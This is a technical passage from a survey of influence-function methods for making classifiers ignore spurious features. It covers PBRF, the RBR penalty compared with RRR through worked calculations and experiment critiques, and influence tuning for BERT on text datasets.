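Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the estimates and retraining disagree. They split the disagreement into five parts:

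1. Retraining may start from the original random parameters, whereas the formula describes a change around the trained ones.
2. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
3. Retraining continues to improve an unfinished network, and the formula leaves this improvement out.
4. The formula assumes that the parameters change in proportion to the example's weight.
5. The solver only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

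Bae and colleagues found that the first three parts were the largest in the neural networks they tested, so they defined a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which already includes those three conditions. To compute it, they start from the trained network and adjust its parameters to raise the loss on the example being removed. Two penalties limit the adjustment, one for changing the network's predictions on the training data and one for moving the parameters away from their trained values.

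They then removed randomly chosen training examples from MNIST and compared the influence estimates with the actual change in test loss. The table shows the correlations:

| Network | Retrained from the start | Training continued from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
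| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates correlate closely with the PBRF but hardly at all with the results of retraining. The correlations with retraining are weaker than many of those Basu and colleagues reported, possibly because they removed only the most influential examples. In their own tests, the correlation dropped sharply for less influential examples.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for finding out what a classifier would have learned from X-rays without hospital tags. That question is about training from the start, while the PBRF describes a small adjustment to a network that has already learned to use the tags and must keep its predictions nearly the same. Their experiments also tested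 removing examples, not changing features.

Later work has disputed how much of the poor match comes from the formula. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). According to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), they argue that the design of the tests explains part of the fragility and that regularisation alone is not enough to fix it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) still lists the starting point and unfinished training as large sources of error, and suggests that averaging over several trained networks can reduce the error from the starting point.

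In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that, because training is random, attribution should measure how removing an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce, rather than a single retrained network. In a small regression task, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also prove, under assumptions that do not include convexity, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through every step of a long training run. This helps explain why influence functions can be useful in deep networks, though differentiating through the run tends to be more accurate.

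To avoid the Hessian, Kreer, Wu and Adam (2025) sample many parameter settings near the trained ones and measure how the losses on two examples vary together (*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*). They report state-of-the-art results in predicting the effects of retraining.

### Training feature attribution

Even an accurate influence score for a training example does not identify which of its features mattered. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

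Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, score individual pixels of training images. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters for a training image and for a test image. The cosine similarity of these gradients is high if a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. They then differentiate this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels and average the result over noisy copies of the image. This resembles Koh and Liang's feature-level estimate but leaves out the inverse Hessian and adjusts for the length of the gradients.

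Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these often selected atypical training images with a high loss. The cosine selected images that looked more like the test image. This resemblance made the explanations easier to understand, but it does not make them more accurate. In Koh and Liang's experiment with dogs and fish, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs.

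A test on CIFAR-10 provides better evidence. Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and took one training step on the result. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The highest-scoring pixels did significantly better than random ones until the share of pixels kept reached 70%. This shows that the scores identify pixels that matter for a single training step, but it does not test the pixels' effect over a full training run.

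Bacha and George also planted a spurious feature by putting a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. They left the cow images unchanged and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the two animals apart. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such test image, GradCAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the problem. The most influential training images were of sheep with the square, and the pixel scores on those images were concentrated on the square.

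In a larger version with CIFAR-10, they varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network got worse at recognising ships with the patch and, eventually, dogs without it. More of the highest-scoring training pixels also fell inside the patch, so the scores tracked the network's growing reliance on it.

The comparison with GradCAM has limited relevance to explanation penalties because the test image did not contain the red square, so GradCAM could not highlight it. RRR and CDEP compute their explanations on training images that do contain the square, and an input gradient or CD score might well detect it there. Showing that tracing a prediction back to the training data gives a better training signal would require comparing the methods on the same patched images.

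## Penalising influence functions on marked features

RBR builds its penalty from the feature-level influence estimate, which Shao and colleagues simplified heavily to make it usable during training. They then compared the penalty with RRR on the same marked images.

### From the influence function to the loss

Apart from a constant factor, the influence of a training example's features on the loss at a test point is

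$$\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Shao and colleagues turn this into a penalty in six steps:

1. Drop the test-loss gradient, because the test set is not available during training. What is left describes the example's influence on the parameters, as a table with one row per parameter and one column per feature.
2. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves only the mixed derivative $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$. Shao and colleagues say the Hessian supplies information about curvature, whereas they mainly want to know which changes to the example would change the model most.
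3. Add up each column of the table. This gives one number per feature, called the influence term below.
4. Multiply the influence term by the feature's input gradient, the same one that RRR uses.
5. Multiply the result by the mask entry.
6. Square it and add up the squares over all features and examples.

In the notation of the RRR loss, with $\ell_n$ for the cross-entropy of example $n$ and $j$ running over the parameters, the influence term is

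$$a_{nd} = \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 \ell_n}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_j}$$

and the full loss is

$$L = \frac1N\sum_{n}\ell_n \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n,d}\left(m_{nd}\; a_{nd}\; \frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2} \;+\; \sum_j\theta_j^2$$

If every $a_{nd}$ were 1, the middle term would be the RRR penalty. RBR therefore multiplies each squared gradient in RRR by the square of an influence term. But the influence term also depends on the parameters, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking either factor.

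The sum in step 3 keeps the computation manageable. A program can add up the gradients for all the parameters and differentiate the total with respect to the input, without storing the full table. For VGG-16, that table would have more than a hundred million rows.

### What remains of an influence function

The mixed derivative describes how the gradient from one example would change if the example's features changed. In plain gradient descent, this is the change in the next update, apart from its sign and the learning rate. The mixed derivative alone does not estimate how far the minimum of the training loss would move.

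Without the Hessian, the score ignores how a shift in the parameters would change the loss on the other examples. Leaving this out made a large difference in Koh and Liang's digit experiment.

Using the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian is equivalent to extreme damping. If damping added a constant far larger than any of the curvatures, all directions would count about equally and the inverse Hessian would be close to a multiple of the identity. λ can absorb the multiple, but the information about which directions are flat is lost.

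For this reason, the evidence on how well influence functions work in deep networks does not transfer directly to RBR. Basu and colleagues and Bae and colleagues tested whether the estimates predict the result of retraining or of a related adjustment to the network. RBR's score doesn't predict either, so poor agreement with retraining does not prove that RBR fails. The score contains no inverse Hessian, so better Hessian approximations would not improve it, and training software can compute the mixed derivative exactly. The successes of full influence functions are also not evidence for RBR.

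Adding up the rows also has the drawback of treating a change of 0.1 in one parameter as equivalent to a change of 0.1 in any other, although parameters can have very different scales. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes $b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$ for a positive $x$ outputs $2x$ both when $a=1$ and $b=2$ and when $a=4$ and $b=0.5$. The influence term is proportional to $a+b$, which is 3 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so the RBR penalty is 2.25 times as large for the second network. The RRR penalty is the same for both.

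### A worked calculation

The two-feature classifier from the description of RRR shows how the new factor behaves. The numbers in this calculation are again an illustration and do not come from Shao and colleagues' experiments. The weights are (1, 2), the input is (1, 1) and the label is 1, so p = 0.953. Feature 2 is spurious. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to weight $j$ is $(p-1)x_j$, and differentiating it with respect to feature 2 gives:

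- For weight 1, p(1 − p) × 2 = 0.090. Changing feature 2 changes the predicted probability, and this changes the gradient for weight 1.
- For weight 2, 0.090 + (p − 1) = 0.043. Feature 2 also multiplies this gradient directly, which adds the negative term.
- The influence term is the sum, 0.133.
- Multiplying by the input gradient of −1.81 gives −0.241.
- The square is 0.058, compared with 3.28 for RRR.

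The RBR penalty is about 56 times smaller here. In their experiments with image networks, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, also found much smaller losses for RBR and searched over larger values of λ to compensate. A larger λ cannot correct for differences in how the two penalties respond to the weights, however. The table varies the weight on the spurious feature and keeps the other weight at 1:

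| Weight on feature 2 | p | Influence term | Input gradient | RBR penalty | RRR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | −0.269 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.832 | 0.000 | −0.398 | 0.000 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.091 | −0.762 | 0.005 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.133 | −1.810 | 0.058 | 3.277 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.046 | −3.946 | 0.034 | 15.574 |

When the weight is zero, the classifier ignores feature 2, but the influence term is still −0.269. Changing feature 2 would change the gradient for weight 2 but not the prediction. A penalty on the influence term alone would therefore penalise a classifier that already does what the developer wants. Multiplying the influence term by the input gradient fixes this, because the input gradient is zero.

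The product is also practically zero at a weight of 0.6, even though the classifier uses feature 2 there. The derivative is 0.084 for weight 1 and −0.084 for weight 2, and these cancel when RBR adds them. The cancellation depends on the input, so a penalty over many examples would not usually reach zero at any one weight. Even so, a low RBR score for a single example is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the feature.

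At the other end of the table, the influence term shrinks because the classifier is confident. When the classifier gets an example right with near certainty, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and changing a feature slightly has little effect on that gradient. The RBR penalty peaks at a weight of about 2.6 and then falls, while the RRR penalty keeps growing. Above that peak, a step of gradient descent on the RBR penalty would raise the spurious weight, and increasing λ would make the step larger.

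Confidence from the relevant feature has the same effect. If the weight on feature 1 rises from 1 to 4 and the spurious weight stays at 2, the RBR penalty falls from 0.058 to 0.0002, while the RRR penalty rises from 3.28 to 3.96.

Ross and colleagues avoided this kind of fading by penalising the gradient of log-probabilities instead of probabilities. RBR keeps that gradient but multiplies it by a factor that fades in the same way. If the example had the label 0, so that the classifier was confidently wrong, the RBR penalty would be 4.2, about 72 times as large as for the correct label. The penalty thus concentrates on examples that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. A spurious feature mostly helps the classifier get its training examples right, so the penalty may be weakest on the examples where the classifier relies on it most.

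The sharper picture that Shao and colleagues present as an advantage of RBR probably has the same cause. They trained small networks on two-dimensional data and plotted two quantities at each point: the input gradient, and the product of that gradient and the influence term. The gradients looked blurry and noisy everywhere, while the product stood out near the decision boundary. They argue that the product describes the model better because the boundary determines the model's behaviour. But the influence term is small wherever a classifier is confidently right, so the product would stand out near the boundary whichever features the classifier used.

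A later experiment is consistent with the worry about confident classifiers. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained networks for 50 epochs on images with grey corner patches, without a penalty, and then switched the penalty on. RRR recovered the lost test accuracy, but RBR did not. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that RBR needed more careful tuning. Fading influence terms could also have contributed, although the two-feature calculation cannot show how much they matter in a network with many parameters and examples.

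### Mask entries of −1

Shao and colleagues allow three values in the mask, where the RRR mask had two. They write that the loss favours features marked −1, discourages features marked 1 and ignores features marked 0. However, the printed loss squares the mask entry, so it penalises features marked −1 and 1 equally.

Moving the mask entry outside the square would give −1 the intended direction, since the loss would fall as the score of a favoured feature grew. But this term would have no lower limit, so training would depend on the classification loss and the penalty on parameter size to keep the scores from growing indefinitely.

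Later implementations avoid the question by using masks that contain only zeros and ones. Friedrich and colleagues keep the identity matrix and the mask inside the square, as in the original RBR loss, but their mask is 1 for wrong reasons and 0 elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also define the mask as an indicator of the spurious signal. With these masks, the printed formula works as a selective penalty.

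The problem affects the two experiments with photographs but not the original experiments with artificial images, where the masks contain only zeros and ones. For the photographs, Shao and colleagues describe masks with 1 on the irrelevant region and −1 everywhere else. If they used the loss as printed, it penalised every pixel of every photograph, including those of the object to be recognised. The penalty would then have acted as general regularisation, and the masks would have had no effect.

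### Toy colours

Several of the experiments use a dataset of small coloured images that Ross and colleagues designed so that two independent rules give the same answer. In images of class 1, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row have different colours. In images of class 2, neither is true. A classifier can learn either rule, since both fit the labels equally well.

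Shao and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 units and penalised either the corner pixels or the top middle pixels. They marked the most important pixels in 25 test images. When they penalised one rule's pixels, the important pixels were mostly those of the other rule. With RRR, the marked pixels in some images covered only part of the other rule or none of it. Shao and colleagues conclude that RBR makes the network learn better rules.

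The comparison does not quite support this conclusion, because the important pixels come from input gradients for the RRR network and from influence functions for the RBR network. The cleaner pictures could therefore come from the explanation method rather than the network. Each network was also judged by the same score it had been trained to lower on the marked pixels. Images that satisfy only one of the two rules would have been a more direct test, since the predicted class would show which rule the network followed.

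### Robustness to small perturbations

Shao and colleagues also tested whether RBR makes a classifier harder to fool with small changes to the input. They trained a network with six hidden layers on the toy colours and on ordinary MNIST digits. No feature was spurious, and the mask was one everywhere, so both RRR and RBR acted as general regularisation.

Shao and colleagues created the altered inputs by adapting the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that moves every input feature by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They replaced the gradient of the loss with the influence function. As the perturbations grew, the accuracy of the RBR network dropped only slightly, while that of the RRR and unpenalised networks fell significantly.

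They conclude that RBR improves adversarial robustness, but their result supports a narrower claim. The attack uses the same quantity that RBR trained the network to make small, an advantage neither competitor had. A network may resist such an attack simply because its influence terms no longer point in a harmful direction.

The influence term is not designed to find harmful directions. In the two-feature example, it is 0.043 for feature 1 and 0.133 for feature 2. A step in the direction of these values raises both features and makes the classifier more confident in the correct label, whereas the standard attack would lower both features. The altered inputs evidently did harm the other two networks in the experiment, but evidence of general robustness would require attacks that use the gradient of the loss.

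### Speed of correction on images with decoys

In their abstract, Shao and colleagues mainly claim that RBR considerably reduces the time needed to correct a classifier. They tested this on DecoyMNIST and on a version of the toy colours dataset with a decoy. In the second, each training image has an extra patch at a random location, coloured according to the image's label. The mask covers every pixel that is irrelevant to both original rules.

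They trained three small networks on each dataset, one without a penalty, one with RRR and one with RBR. The DecoyMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, and the colour networks had one layer of 10. Without a penalty, the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell to chance. RBR lowered the test loss and raised test accuracy in far fewer epochs than RRR.

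The experiment supports the claim that RBR can correct these networks, but it is less convincing about relative speed. How fast a penalty takes effect depends on λ, and Shao and colleagues chose a value for each method from the relative sizes of the penalty and the classification loss. They do not show how the learning curves change with λ, so RRR with a stronger penalty might have been as fast as RBR. Each epoch also takes longer with RBR, so needing fewer epochs saves less time than it seems to.

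On DecoyMNIST, Shao and colleagues also drew influence maps and gradient maps for all three networks, which is a fairer comparison than the one on the toy colours. The unpenalised network mainly used the patches. With either penalty, the important pixels were mostly on the digits, and Shao and colleagues describe RBR's effect as being as appealing as RRR's. The clearest difference was between the explanation methods, with less noise in the influence maps than in the gradient maps.

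Friedrich and colleagues' results also suggest that the two penalties end up in much the same place on this kind of task. They trained a small convolutional network five times with each method, on DecoyMNIST and on a similar dataset that adds the patches to pictures of clothes:

| Training | Test accuracy, digits | Test accuracy, clothes |
|---|---|---|
| No patches in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Patches, no penalty | 78.9% | 58.3% |
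| Patches, RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Patches, RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% |

Both methods recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the patches. RBR did slightly better on digits and RRR on clothes. An influence term therefore brings no consistent gain in final accuracy when the spurious feature is a separate patch that the mask covers exactly. CDEP also brought no improvement in that case.

### Source tags on photographs of horses

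The more realistic tests use photographs. PASCAL VOC 2007 contains pictures of everyday scenes with twenty classes of object. Some of the horse pictures have text in the bottom left corner that names their source, and earlier research had found that a network trained on the collection used these tags to recognise horses.

Shao and colleagues limited the task to horses and dogs and fine-tuned a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. They measured the network's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on horses and its accuracy on dogs. Without a penalty, balanced accuracy was 99% in training and 87% at test, and the input gradients were often concentrated on the source tags. They then trained two more networks to avoid the tags, one with RRR and one with RBR.

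In the paper's example images, neither penalised network gives much weight to the tags. The RBR network's important pixels overlap with the horse or its rider, while the RRR network's seldom fall on the animal. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the rider could also be a spurious feature, because a network that associates riders with horses might misclassify a dog with a rider, but they concentrate on the tags.

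### Leaf tissue and its background

The second set of photographs comes from plant research. Each shows pieces of leaf on a nutrient solution, and the task is to tell healthy tissue from tissue inoculated with *Cercospora*, a fungus that causes leaf spots. Even when a diseased spot was clearly visible, the unpenalised VGG-16 often relied on the edge of the background or irrelevant parts of the leaf, which a plant scientist would not accept as signs of disease.

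The spurious feature here is the background, which, unlike a source tag, takes up a large part of the picture and has no distinct content that a person would recognise as a clue. Shao and colleagues obtained annotations of the background and penalised all of it. After training with RBR, the important pixels in their examples fell on the diseased spots. RRR also made the maps more concise, but its maps did not always highlight an obvious spot.

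### Randomising the marked and unmarked regions

Example images cannot show how common these improvements are, so Shao and colleagues also altered the whole test set in two ways. In one version, they randomised the pixels that the mask marks as irrelevant. A network that relies on the right features should still do well on these images. In the other version, they randomised everything except the marked region, and such a network should do badly because only the tag or the background remains intact. The table gives the accuracy of each network:

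| Images | Randomised region | Desired result | No penalty | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Source tag | High | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs | Everything else | Low | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Plants | Background | High | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Plants | Leaf tissue | Low | 70% | 54% | 51% |

On the horse and dog images, RBR met only half of the test's requirements. Accuracy with the tag region randomised rose from 71% to 84%. But with everything else randomised, the network still classified 76% of the images correctly, slightly more than the unpenalised network. By the paper's own test, this does not show that the network relied less on the source tag.

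Shao and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by comparing each network's two results. The RBR network did better with the object intact (84%) than with the tag region intact (76%), while the unpenalised network did better with the tag region intact. They infer that RBR made the network take more information from the object. That seems right, but a network can learn more about horses and still rely on tags. By the same comparison, RRR did better than RBR, with a gap of 16 points against 8.

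They also note that RRR's accuracy was lower than RBR's. This is a disadvantage when the tag is randomised, where RRR was 3 points behind. When only the tag region is intact, lower accuracy is better, and RRR's 65% was the lowest of the three. The figures suggest that RBR taught the network more about the animals, and that RRR did more to reduce its use of the tag.

The results for plants are more favourable to RBR. It reduced accuracy on images with the leaf tissue randomised from 70% to 51%, close to chance, so the network could no longer classify well from the background alone. It also raised accuracy on images with the background randomised from 50% to 62%. RRR largely removed the network's ability to classify by background too, but it raised accuracy from leaf tissue by only 4 points. This is the paper's best evidence that RBR can do something RRR does not.

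Even so, 62% is only 12 points above guessing. The paper gives two figures for the unpenalised network's accuracy on unaltered plant images, 82% and 87%. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the test rather than the network, because randomised pixels are unlike anything in the training images and may disturb a network even if it ignores the background in normal pictures. The paper also doesn't report the penalised networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs, which a developer would need to know before using either method.

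The table gives one figure per network, without repeated runs or a measure of variation. This matters most for the smaller differences, such as the 3 points between RBR and RRR on images with randomised tags, or the 2-point rise that counts against RBR. A more direct test of the source tags would have been to add them to pictures of dogs and count how many the network then classified as horses.

The unclear role of the −1 entries also makes these results harder to interpret. On the plant images, the network's shift from background to leaf tissue suggests that the penalty was selective in practice, since shrinking all scores equally would give the network no obvious reason to rely on the leaf. On the horses and dogs, RBR improved accuracy whichever region was randomised. General regularisation could have the same effect by making the network less sensitive to noise, so this result does not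 establish that the mask was responsible.

### Limits that the paper states

Shao and colleagues warn that the penalty needs a faithful explanation, and that training may not converge without one. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, RBR was hard to train because the gradients could explode, so they had to cap the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that the method can also fail to remove reliance on spurious features in deeper networks.

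Shao and colleagues also leave the use of RBR on non-convex and non-differentiable models for future work, though they note that approximate influence functions can still be informative for such models. Their own networks were already non-convex, but the small ones used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and so had well-defined second derivatives everywhere. A standard VGG-16 uses ordinary ReLUs, so the photograph experiments are a first test of the non-differentiable case.

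All the experiments used masks prepared before training, and no person corrected a model interactively. Shao and colleagues propose letting people inspect explanations and give feedback while the model learns. They add that RBR cannot use more complex feedback, such as a statement that colour is irrelevant to the classification, which a mask over pixels cannot express.

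## Penalising influence between training examples

A mask cannot mark the length of a sentence or the hospital that took an X-ray, because neither belongs to particular words or pixels. *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) replaces the mask with a second label for each training example that records its spurious attribute, which for an X-ray could be the hospital.

The method picks a training example as a probe and compares two groups of other examples with the same class label, one that shares the probe's attribute and one that does not. If the attribute is irrelevant, both groups should influence the classifier's treatment of the probe about equally, so the loss penalises the difference in influence.

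### Gradient similarity as a measure of influence

A full influence function needs the inverse Hessian, which is expensive for a large network. Han and Tsvetkov leave it out and compare two loss gradients directly. Writing $g(z)=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ for the gradient on example $z$, they define the influence of $z$ on the probe $q$ as

$$I(z,q)=\frac{g(z)\cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert}$$

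Bacha and George later used this cosine similarity to score the pixels of training images. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if a small training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on $q$.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating every comparison. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found in *RelatIF* that the examples with the highest influence scores are often outliers or mislabelled.

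The cosine poorly predicts the effect of removing an example and retraining. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares the effect of one training step with the effect that the inverse Hessian predicts. In two controlled tests, the two rankings of training examples were almost unrelated (Kendall rank correlations of 0.04 and 0.06). This matters less for a penalty, which only needs a score that differs between the groups when the classifier relies on the attribute.

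### The loss and a worked case

With $k$ examples in each group, the influence loss is

$$J=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(a_i,q)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(b_i,q)\Big)^2$$

where the $a_i$ are in group A and the $b_i$ in group B.

An invented classifier with the logit $w_1ux_1+w_2vx_2$ illustrates how the penalty behaves. Feature $x_1$ is relevant, and $x_2$ is the spurious attribute, coded as 1 or −1. The weights $u$ and $v$ form the network's internal representation, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ turn it into an output. Every example below has label 1, and the probe is (1, 1).

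The gradient on an example is $(p-1)$ times the vector $(ux_1,\,vx_2,\,w_1x_1,\,w_2x_2)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1. The factor $p-1$ is negative for every example, so it cancels in the cosine. The table keeps $u$ and $w_1$ at 1 and compares two values for the spurious weights:

| | Cosine with probe, v = w₂ = 2 | Cosine with probe, v = w₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 1) | 0.949 | 0.976 |
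| A: (3, 1) | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| B: (2, −1) | −0.316 | 0.759 |
| B: (3, −1) | −0.124 | 0.809 |
| Average of A minus average of B | 1.129 | 0.182 |
| Influence loss J | 1.274 | 0.033 |

With the larger spurious weights, the cosines in group B are negative, so a training step on those examples would raise the loss on the probe. With the smaller weights, a step on either group would lower that loss almost equally.

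Cancelling $p-1$ also avoids a weakness of RBR, whose penalty fades when the classifier is confidently right. At the larger weights, the classifier gives (2, 1) a probability of 0.998 and (2, −1) a probability of 0.12, so it misclassifies the second. The second example's gradient is more than 350 times as long as the first's, but this doesn't affect the cosine.

However, the loss does not measure the attribute's effect on the output. If $v$ is 2 and $w_2$ is 0, the classifier ignores the attribute, but J is still 0.67 because the representation contains it. In a logistic regression applied directly to $x_1$ and $x_2$, the cosines depend only on the inputs, so changing the weights cannot lower J. Influence tuning therefore needs a network whose representation can change.

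*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that if separate parameters process the relevant and spurious features, the dot product of two examples' output gradients is the sum of a relevant part and a spurious part. This helps explain why the group difference can reveal a spurious feature. The invented classifier meets this condition, but a real network usually shares parameters between features, so the two parts will not separate as cleanly.

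### Computing the gradient and alternating the updates

Lowering J by gradient descent requires the derivative of each cosine with respect to the parameters. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two gradients, $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ the same vectors scaled to length 1, and $c$ their cosine. Han and Tsvetkov's result can be written as

$$\nabla_\theta c=\frac{H_1(\hat g_2-c\,\hat g_1)}{\lVert g_1\rVert}+\frac{H_2(\hat g_1-c\,\hat g_2)}{\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

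Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss on each of the two examples. The formula multiplies them by vectors and never inverts them, so a program does not have to store them. To get the gradient of J, we subtract the formula's average over group B from its average over group A and multiply by twice the difference in influence.

Han and Tsvetkov alternate between normal training and rounds of updates on J, rather than adding J to the classification loss. The method has no λ, so the strength of the penalty depends on how often the J rounds occur, how long they last and how large their steps are.

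Han and Tsvetkov alternated these rounds with ordinary steps because a method that explains a model's decisions assumes that the model has already had some ordinary training. They think that adding J to the ordinary loss might also work, but they did not try it. In one experiment, they ran a round of five passes after every 50 ordinary steps. Each pass used 75 random probes, with five examples from each group per probe.

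### Embedding tuning

The researchers also tested a version that takes less computation, called embedding tuning. A BERT classifier converts a text into a vector, called an embedding, and its last layer multiplies the embedding by a set of weights for each class. If the influence calculation includes only the last-layer weights for the correct class, the gradient is $(p-1)$ times the embedding, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. The influence of one example on another with the same label is then the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

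Computing this similarity takes no derivatives, so training only has to differentiate once. But the score leaves out the effect of the last layer. In the invented classifier, J would stay at 1.274 for any value of $w_2$ as long as $v$ was 2.

Similarity between embeddings is not generally interchangeable with influence. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that retrieving training examples by similarity selects different examples than gradient-based methods do, although the retrieved examples had some of the same desirable properties.

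### Results on two text datasets

Han and Tsvetkov tested both versions with BERT on two datasets in which they knew the spurious attribute:

- **TextLen** has 1,500 training sentences, which the classifier must label as short (about 15 words) or long (about 25). Each sentence starts with an added word. In training, "Negative." precedes 90% of the short sentences and "Positive." precedes 90% of the long ones. In the test set, the added word is unrelated to length.
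- **MSGS** has 5,000 training sentences, and the label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The spurious attribute is whether "the" or "a" comes first. It predicts the label for 99.7% of the training sentences and 66.7% of the test sentences.

The baseline was adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the embedding. While the second classifier learns to do this, the shared network learns to make it fail, which should remove the attribute from the embedding. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs:

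| Training | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Added words deleted from the data | 85.0% | not tested |

On TextLen, influence tuning recovered half of the accuracy lost to the added words, and embedding tuning recovered about 70%. On MSGS, influence tuning did slightly better than embedding tuning. Han and Tsvetkov suggest that the grammatical rule may be spread across all of BERT's layers, in which case a score based only on the last layer would miss some of it.

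Both versions were significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning on both datasets. The evidence that they beat adversarial training is weaker. The paper claims a significant improvement over it, but the reported p-values only compare each method with ordinary fine-tuning. Influence tuning led adversarial training by 2 points on TextLen and 5 on MSGS. On TextLen, its hyperparameter search space was also larger, with 108 combinations against 24 for adversarial training.

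Han and Tsvetkov did not compare their method with a penalty on input features. TextLen would have suited this comparison, since the added word is always in the same place and a mask could cover it exactly. Deleting the word worked better than any of the training methods. MSGS is a better case for attribute labels, because its sentences can contain both articles and only their order is spurious, which a list of forbidden words cannot express.

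They also measured the difference in average influence between groups A and B for 40 probes. On TextLen, it ended at 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.035 after influence tuning and 0.019 in a network trained without the added words. Each round of influence updates brought the difference close to zero, but it rose again during the ordinary steps that followed, evidently because the classification loss kept making the network rely on the attribute again.

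Han and Tsvetkov also tried limiting the attribute labels to a random part of the training set. With labels for 5% to 20% of the examples, both versions still beat ordinary fine-tuning. They did not always beat adversarial training, which had access to all the labels, although Han and Tsvetkov report that they beat the baselines. On MSGS, influence tuning reached 81.7% accuracy with 5% of the labels and 80.5% with 10%, both below adversarial training's 83.4%.

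The averages in this experiment also exclude runs that failed to fit the training data, up to two of the five for each setting. A developer could detect such a failure and restart training, but the method is less reliable than the averages suggest. The results were also erratic, since influence tuning on MSGS did better with half the labels (93.6%) than with all of them (88.2%).

Han and Tsvetkov describe both datasets as controlled tests. They hope the method can reduce gender and racial bias in systems that detect toxic text, but acknowledge that people would have to annotate the suspected attribute first.

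### What an attribute label can and cannot express

An attribute label can describe a property of the whole example, such as its length, style or source. It can also record whether an object is present without giving its location. For example, some images of skin lesions include a ruler, and a yes-or-no label for whether each image contains one would be enough.

In return, the method needs examples with the same class label but different attributes. If group B is empty, there is nothing to compare. The method would therefore not work on ColorMNIST or DecoyMNIST, where the digit determines the colour or the patch brightness in every training image. RRR, by contrast, needed only a mask on DecoyMNIST. In the skin-lesion data, the method could compare images with and without coloured patches only among the benign images.

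Exceptions may be very rare even when they exist. MSGS has about 15 among its 5,000 training sentences, so a random 5% of the data would contain fewer than one on average. Results with so few labels must therefore depend on at most a handful of sentences.

Other methods based on attribute labels have the same requirement. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025), which compares gradients from batches with different mixtures of attributes, explicitly assumes that every combination of class and attribute occurs in the data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) instead uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the spurious attribute. A developer who can create such pairs does not have to find exceptions in the original data, but the pairs may be difficult to create for an attribute like writing style.

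### Later work with attribution and attribute labels

Later work has mostly used training-data attribution to change the training data rather than to define a penalty. *Better than Balancing* removes the examples that contribute most to a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. *IFFair* (2025) reweights training examples according to their influence on different demographic groups.

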